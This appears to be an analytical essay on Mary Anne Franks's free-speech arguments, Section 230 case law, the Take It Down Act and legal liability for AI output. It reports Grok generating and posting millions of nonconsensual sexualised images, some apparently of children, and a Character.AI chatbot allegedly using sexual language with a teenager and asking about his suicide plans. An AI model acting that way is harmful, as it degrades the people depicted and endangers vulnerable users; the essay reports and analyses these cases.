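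The Knight First Amendment Institute, which published the essay, has proposed a way to rely less on platforms. Its policy director, Nadine Farid Johnson, told the same hearing that if Congress amends Section 230, it should protect only platforms that meet standards for privacy, transparency and interoperability. Interoperability would let users take their data and contacts to a competing service, so a user who disliked a platform's new rules could leave without losing touch with her friends. This approach also wouldn't require courts to decide which posts were harmful.

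### New owners and new rules

Legal developments have favoured Franks. Florida and Texas passed laws in 2021 to limit what large platforms could remove, and the Supreme Court considered both in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). The Court sent the cases back because the lower courts had not examined everything the laws covered. But Justice Elena Kagan explained in the majority opinion that a platform engages in expression when it selects and arranges other people's posts under its own standards. Texas could not interfere with those choices to create what it considered a better balance of views.

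The companies have used that freedom in ways Franks did not anticipate in her essay. Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 and later renamed it X. He restored many banned accounts, including Donald Trump's that November and Alex Jones's in December 2023, a little over five years after Twitter had permanently suspended Jones. Hickey and colleagues (2025), in *X under Musk's leadership*, found that weekly hate speech was about 50 percent higher than in the months before the purchase and stayed elevated until at least May 2023. The increase began shortly before Musk took over, so his policies can't explain all of it.

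In January 2025 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and relaxed its rules on hateful posts. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, presented the changes as a return to free expression and acknowledged that Meta would catch less harmful material. By choosing to replace fact-checkers with notes written by users, Meta returned to counterspeech a little over five years after Franks wrote that platforms were learning its limits.

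Senator Ted Cruz told the March 2026 hearing that Musk's purchase was "one of the most important steps for free speech in decades" and showed that the market could correct censorship. Like Franks, Cruz trusts private companies to experiment, though the two hope for different results.

By March 2025, Franks had lost most of her optimism. In *Written Testimony of Dr. Mary Anne Franks*, Franks (2025) told a Senate subcommittee that Big Tech and the Trump administration were so close that they "can hardly be distinguished from each other". Musk had spent a quarter of a billion dollars to help elect Trump and then taken a government post. He and the heads of Meta, Google, Apple and Amazon had stood near the president at his inauguration. Pressure from advertisers had also weakened. A small industry group that helped companies keep their ads away from extremist material had closed in August 2024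 after X targeted it.

This is a serious problem for the essay, because its remedy depends on platforms being independent of government. When a reporter asked Trump whether Meta had changed its rules because of his threats against Zuckerberg, he answered "probably". If that is right, the state influenced what people could say by frightening a private company. Franks cites a 2024 Supreme Court decision that forbids officials to coerce companies in this way. But she also describes technology executives as eager to please Trump in exchange for favourable treatment, and a company content with that bargain is unlikely to challenge it in court.

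In the same testimony, Franks still insisted that a private company may ignore, delete or reject speech without committing censorship. That is consistent with the essay, but it leaves her no legal way to challenge X or Meta over lawful speech. Her proposed way around the First Amendment depends on the platforms' own First Amendment rights, which allowed Twitter to ban Jones and later allowed Musk to reinstate him.

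### Section 230 in the courts

*Moody* also gave people who sue platforms a new argument. Section 230 covers only other people's speech, so if a feed of recommended posts is the platform's own expression, the law may not block a lawsuit over the recommendations. A federal appeals court accepted this reasoning in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a case about a ten-year-old girl who died after TikTok recommended a video of a choking challenge to her. In 2023 Franks had proposed a different rule, which would protect algorithms that restrict harmful content but not those that amplify it. That distinction is hard to apply to ranking, because moving one post down a feed moves another up.

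The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, has kept the older view of recommendations but made Section 230 less useful in another way. In its August 2026 decision in *California v. Meta*, the court held that Section 230 can provide a defence to liability but not immunity from a lawsuit, according to Law360's *Meta Loses Appeal Days Before Social Media Trial Begins*. A defendant who is immune from suit can usually appeal as soon as a judge refuses to dismiss the case. A defendant with an ordinary defence usually has to wait until the case ends, and may have to hand over internal documents and go through a trial first. Cope (2026) criticises the decision in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*. Stanciuc (2026), in *The court refused the one question Meta needed answered*, reports that the decision let 2,400 lawsuits over social media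 addiction proceed without settling how far Section 230 reaches.

Mike Masnick, writing on Techdirt's *section 230* page, argues that the statute's main benefit was ending bogus cases as early as possible, and that the court has taken that benefit away. Franks, by contrast, argued in her 2024 testimony that forcing companies to disclose documents in lawsuits helps legislators and future victims even when the person suing loses. The cross-check programme is a good example of what such documents might reveal. But small services would bear the cost as well as Meta, and some would probably delete lawful posts to avoid it.

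Masnick overstates the change, because judges can still dismiss a case early under Section 230. In November 2026, the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of most of a sex-trafficking victim's claims against Meta in *Jane Doe v. Facebook, Inc*, an unpublished ruling that is not binding precedent. The judges rejected her claims that Instagram had failed to ban traffickers, had recommended them to vulnerable users, had not verified ages and identities, and had failed to warn people. They revived only her claim that Instagram lacked an adequate way to report sex trafficking, since Meta could improve its reporting tool without necessarily monitoring posts. The trial court must still decide whether California law supports that claim.

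## How the argument carries over to AI-generated content

"The Free Speech Black Hole" mentions deep fakes only in passing. Franks and the law professor Ari Ezra Waldman wrote about them at greater length the same year. Since 2025 she has also commented on chatbots, a federal law about intimate images, and Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI built into X. She doesn't connect these comments to the essay, so any link between them is an inference.

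### Fake images and counterspeech

In *Sex, Lies, and Videotape*, Franks and Waldman (2019) argue that deep fakes mislead the public and silence the people they depict. They call some fakes "effectively unanswerable" because a woman can't speak back to a sexual image that looks just like a real one. A synthetic intimate image is a sexual image of a real person that is made or altered with software without that person's consent. On their view, such an image is unanswerable speech in Franks's sense.

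The comparison with real photographs isn't exact, because a woman in a synthetic image can truthfully say that it is fake, and sometimes viewers already know. From late December 2025, X users flooded Grok with requests to undress people in real photographs, and Grok posted the results from its own account. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reported at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, about 23,000 of them depicting children. According to MLex's *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days* (2026), the group worked from a random sample of 20,000 images, so its figure for children must rest on only about 100 sampled images. "Sexualised" is also a broad word, since many users asked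 for bikinis rather than nudity.

Grok's name on a picture gave viewers reason to think it was fake, but the picture could still do harm. In a 2024 Center for Democracy and Technology survey, described in The Politic's *Undressed by Algorithm*, students, parents and teachers said that fake and authentic intimate images do similarly serious harm. The better argument for calling these images unanswerable is therefore about humiliation and has little to do with truth. Franks and Waldman also make this argument when they describe the injury as one to dignity.

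They offer less evidence for their claim about silencing. To show that women will leave online spaces, they cite the writer Jessica Valenti, who took a break from social media after a threat against her daughter, not after a deepfake. A closer example came later. Spitfire News' *Is Grok liable for sexual harassment?* recounts that the actress Jenna Ortega said she had deleted her Twitter account after seeing deepfakes of herself as a minor. It is unclear how many other women have done the same.

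### The Take It Down Act

Franks and Waldman also respond to the fear that governments will use speech laws against minorities. They accept that American legislatures have often done so, but argue that a careful law is still possible. The Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed on 19 May 2025, is a test of that claim.

The TAKE IT DOWN Act makes it a federal crime to publish an intimate image of someone without their consent, whether the image is real or AI-generated. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the victim is a minor. The first conviction came on 9 April 2026, after an Ohio man pleaded guilty, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz, Klobuchar Mark One Year of TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2026). Since 19 May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces this duty and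 can seek more than $53,000 per violation.

Much of the criminal part comes from language that Franks drafted, including its term "digital forgery", which she prefers to "deepfake". *A "Victory for Survivors" or "Bittersweet News"* (Williams, 2025) quotes a post in which she called the removal part a "poison pill". Franks explained why on a podcast with Renée DiResta and others, *Digital Forgeries, Real Felonies* (2025). Someone who files a copyright complaint risks a penalty for lying, but the new act has no comparable deterrent, so she expected so many bad-faith complaints that genuine ones would get lost. The removal part also covers more than the criminal part, which she considered a serious constitutional problem.

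Franks also objects that the removal duty may not cover deepfakes. The duty uses the definition of an intimate image from an older statute that lets victims sue, and she reads that statute as covering only authentic images. The Congressional Research Service says it is unsettled whether the older statute applies to altered images. The Senate committee says the duty does cover deepfakes, but a platform facing a penalty could raise Franks's argument.

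Franks's criticism of the removal duty is close to Anupam Chander's objection to her own plan for distributor liability, which is that platforms would delete whatever drew a complaint. The two rules differ because someone suing a distributor has to prove in court that the material is unlawful, but a cautious platform may delete it before a court rules. Becca Branum of the Center for Democracy and Technology pointed out on the same podcast that a single post earns a platform very little money, which is a reason to delete it under either rule.

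Franks also distrusts the people who will enforce the act. Trump told Congress that he would use it for himself, because "nobody gets treated worse than I do online". Franks told Feiner (2026), in *America's dangerous, messy deepfakes crackdown is here*, that the FTC might spare the worst companies and go after sites the administration dislikes, such as Wikipedia. Her worry is very close to the civil-libertarian argument that she and Waldman had rejected. She can reply that they asked for a well-written law and Congress passed a bad one, but better wording would only partly restrain a partisan enforcer.

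The act's history also fits Frederick Schauer's view that the First Amendment's magnetism depends on political and cultural circumstances. Franks recalled that Congress had considered narrower bills almost every year since 2016, and that objections from civil liberties groups or Republicans had stopped them. Then a much broader bill passed the House 409 to 2, with support from Melania Trump and several large platforms. Franks found this suspicious. Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress offered a more innocent explanation, that the bill addressed one specific problem and had started out with bipartisan support. Under either explanation, free-speech objections lost much of their force when the politics changed.

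The act does not give victims a new right to sue, but a separate bill, the DEFIANCE Act, would. The Senate fast-tracked that bill in January 2026, according to the American Inns of Court's *Unmoderated and Unhinged*, but it had not become law by March.

### Whether AI output is speech

The debate about chatbots concerns words more than pictures. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the makers of Character.AI after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. She alleged one of its chatbots used sexually suggestive language with him and asked whether he had a plan to kill himself. The company replied that the First Amendment barred her claims.

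Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* (2025) quotes Franks on such cases. Even if a chatbot's output is speech, she said, it isn't automatically protected, because incitement, threats and sexual exploitation can consist of words. She also blamed 30 years of Section 230 rulings for a "tendency to treat everything that happens online as if it were speech". She and Danielle Citron had made the same complaint in 2020. "The Free Speech Black Hole" traces a similar habit to John Perry Barlow.

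Franks's complaint that conduct gets treated as speech once it moves online is weaker for chatbots than it was for Armslist. A gun sale doesn't look like speech until someone moves it to a website, but a chatbot produces sentences that people read for what they say. Her other point, that speech can be unprotected, applies better to AI-generated content.

Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson give the best-known defence of protecting AI output in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023). They argue that a program has no rights of its own, but people have a right to read its output and to use it to express themselves. Branum, making a similar argument, told Bloomberg Government that if output had no protection, a state could require chatbots to recognise only two genders. Volokh added that emotional manipulation doesn't set chatbots apart, since "most great literature" is manipulative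 too. He doubted that a jury should decide whether *Romeo and Juliet* portrays teenage suicide too favourably.

Others deny that the output is speech. Peter Salib, in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024), argues that a model's output doesn't communicate what any person means to say. David Atkinson and colleagues argued in 2025 that because a model intends nothing, users can't claim a free-speech right to receive its output. Matthew Bergman, a lawyer for several of the families suing Character.AI, described the technology to Bloomberg as "purely a process of statistical correlation".

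Branum's example is a good reason to be wary of this position. A government that could dictate what a chatbot says about gender or race would have great influence over what people read, whether or not the chatbot can intend anything. Franks's approach avoids that danger because the government would still need to show that the words belong to an unprotected category. But her approach is harder to apply, because a chatbot that encourages a depressed teenager over several months may never produce a single sentence that counts as a threat or incitement.

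In May 2025 the judge in *Garcia* let most of the claims proceed without choosing between these positions. She said she was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech, but she didn't rule that it wasn't. She allowed the company to raise its users' right to receive speech, but did not decide whether that right would defeat the mother's claims. The parties settled in January 2026, so no higher court answered the question in that case.

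### When the company's own system makes the image

Section 230 covers only information that someone else provided, and it defines a provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. When Grok generates a new picture at a user's request, xAI looks much more like a provider than Facebook does when a user uploads a photograph.

Musk blamed the users. Franks told The Politic that this was no defence, because "some kind of contribution or development" is enough to lose Section 230's protection, and Grok easily met that standard. Courts have usually required more. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), the Ninth Circuit held that a website loses protection when it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful, but not when it only offers a neutral tool. Grok probably meets this stricter standard too, because the user supplies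 a clothed photograph and a short instruction, and Grok adds the nudity, which is the part that makes the image unlawful.

Senator Ron Wyden, who co-wrote Section 230, also says it doesn't cover chatbots such as Grok, according to Gizmodo's *Section 230 Doesn't Cover Elon Musk's Ass*. By contrast, the law firm Crowell & Moring argues in *The Pipe, Not the Posts* that the protection extends to generative AI platforms. Swift (2026) noted in *Outcry over Grok images highlights key US legal question about AI* that when the Grok scandal broke, courts had yet to decide whether a generative model creates its output or only hosts it.

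The facts support Franks's reading of Section 230 more than they support the essay's remedy. Nothing in the First Amendment stopped xAI from refusing these requests. Spitfire News reported that in 2025, after users had Grok edit a streamer's selfie so that she appeared to have semen on her face, Grok began declining that particular request within days. The Yale law professor Scott Shapiro told The Politic that xAI had guardrails on other subjects and "just chose not to do it" for sexual images. xAI had the freedom that Franks describes in the essay, and it used that freedom to build the tool and leave it largely unrestricted.

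### One image and who answers for it

Suppose a woman called Nora posts a photograph of herself at a conference. A man she knows replies by asking Grok to show her naked, and Grok posts the picture under her photograph.

The man is the easiest person to hold responsible. He could argue that Grok published the image, but he asked for it in public and knew where the answer would appear. Nora might also sue him for intentionally causing her emotional distress or for misusing her image, once she finds out who he is. The theories about AI output make little difference to his liability, because no one in the debate thinks using software excuses a person from the law. If he had asked for an image of her in a bikini, the federal criminal law might not apply, since the image may not be explicit enough.

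xAI's position depends much more on the theory. If the output has protection through users' rights, xAI can defend the man's right to make the picture and other people's right to see it. Nora could still win, but only under a law narrow enough to satisfy the First Amendment. There is some precedent for such a law. In *State v. Casillas* (2020), the Minnesota Supreme Court upheld the state's ban on sharing real intimate images even under the strictest standard of review. But that case relied on privacy, and Franks says that fake images "need a different theory", closer to defamation. Defamation law is an awkward fit too if everyone in the thread can see that Grok made the picture.

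Under Franks's approach, a court would ask whether the picture belongs to a kind of speech the law may punish, and xAI couldn't use Section 230 to avoid the question. If the output isn't speech, xAI has no free-speech defence, and Nora could sue over the generator as she could over any other badly designed product. A criminal case against xAI would be harder under any of these theories. Franks thought there was a plausible argument for prosecuting Grok if the law counts it as a person, but expected complications. A prosecutor would more likely charge the company, and would have to show that it knowingly published Nora's picture.

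Now suppose the man makes the picture with another company's app and uploads it to X himself. X is then an ordinary host, and Section 230 would generally protect it from Nora's lawsuit even after she complained. If Franks is wrong about the definition, though, the Take It Down Act would require X to remove the picture within 48 hours. Section 230's protection doesn't depend on whether AI output is speech, because it covers the hosting of "information". Citron and Franks proposed an amendment in 2020 that would replace that word with "speech". Under that amendment, X would lose its protection for hosting the picture if a court held that AI output isn't speech.

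If the man keeps the picture on his own phone, he hasn't published it, and the federal crime doesn't apply. Minnesota's law tries to close this gap by regulating the tool. From 1 August 2026, it banned technology that adds a realistic "intimate part" to someone's picture, with penalties of $500,000 per violation, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. xAI sued five days before the law took effect, arguing that it restricts protected speech. Minnesota replied that the law is narrowly tailored to curb the spread of nonconsensual images, as Reuters' *Elon Musk's xAI loses Court Bid To Block Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Ban* (2026) reported. This defence is slightly awkward because the law applies before anyone has spread an image.

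On 4 September, a federal judge refused to suspend the law, mainly because xAI had waited almost three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm. A federal appeals court then temporarily blocked the law, MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) reported on 2 October. Neither order is a final ruling on xAI's free-speech claim. The First Amendment applies directly here because this dispute, unlike those in the essay, concerns a state's law.

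The attorneys general of Oregon and Virginia instead used state consumer-protection law, filing separate suits against Musk's companies on 23 November 2026. They allege that the companies disregarded safety when they built and released Grok, and that Grok had a "spicy mode" designed to produce nudity (AP, *Lawsuits allege Musk's Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity*, 2026). Oregon also wants the companies to give up any profits from the tool (Nanguneri, *Oregon sues Musk company over tool on X*, 2026).

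The Oregon Department of Justice's *Oregon Attorney General Rayfield and Virginia Attorney General Jay Jones Hold Grok* (2026) accuses the companies of promoting X and Grok as safe. A court would decide that claim by comparing what the companies told customers with what the product did. It might not have to decide whether Grok's pictures are speech, and Section 230 doesn't protect a company's own advertising. But a company that promised nothing about safety would be harder to sue this way, even if its software made the same picture of Nora.
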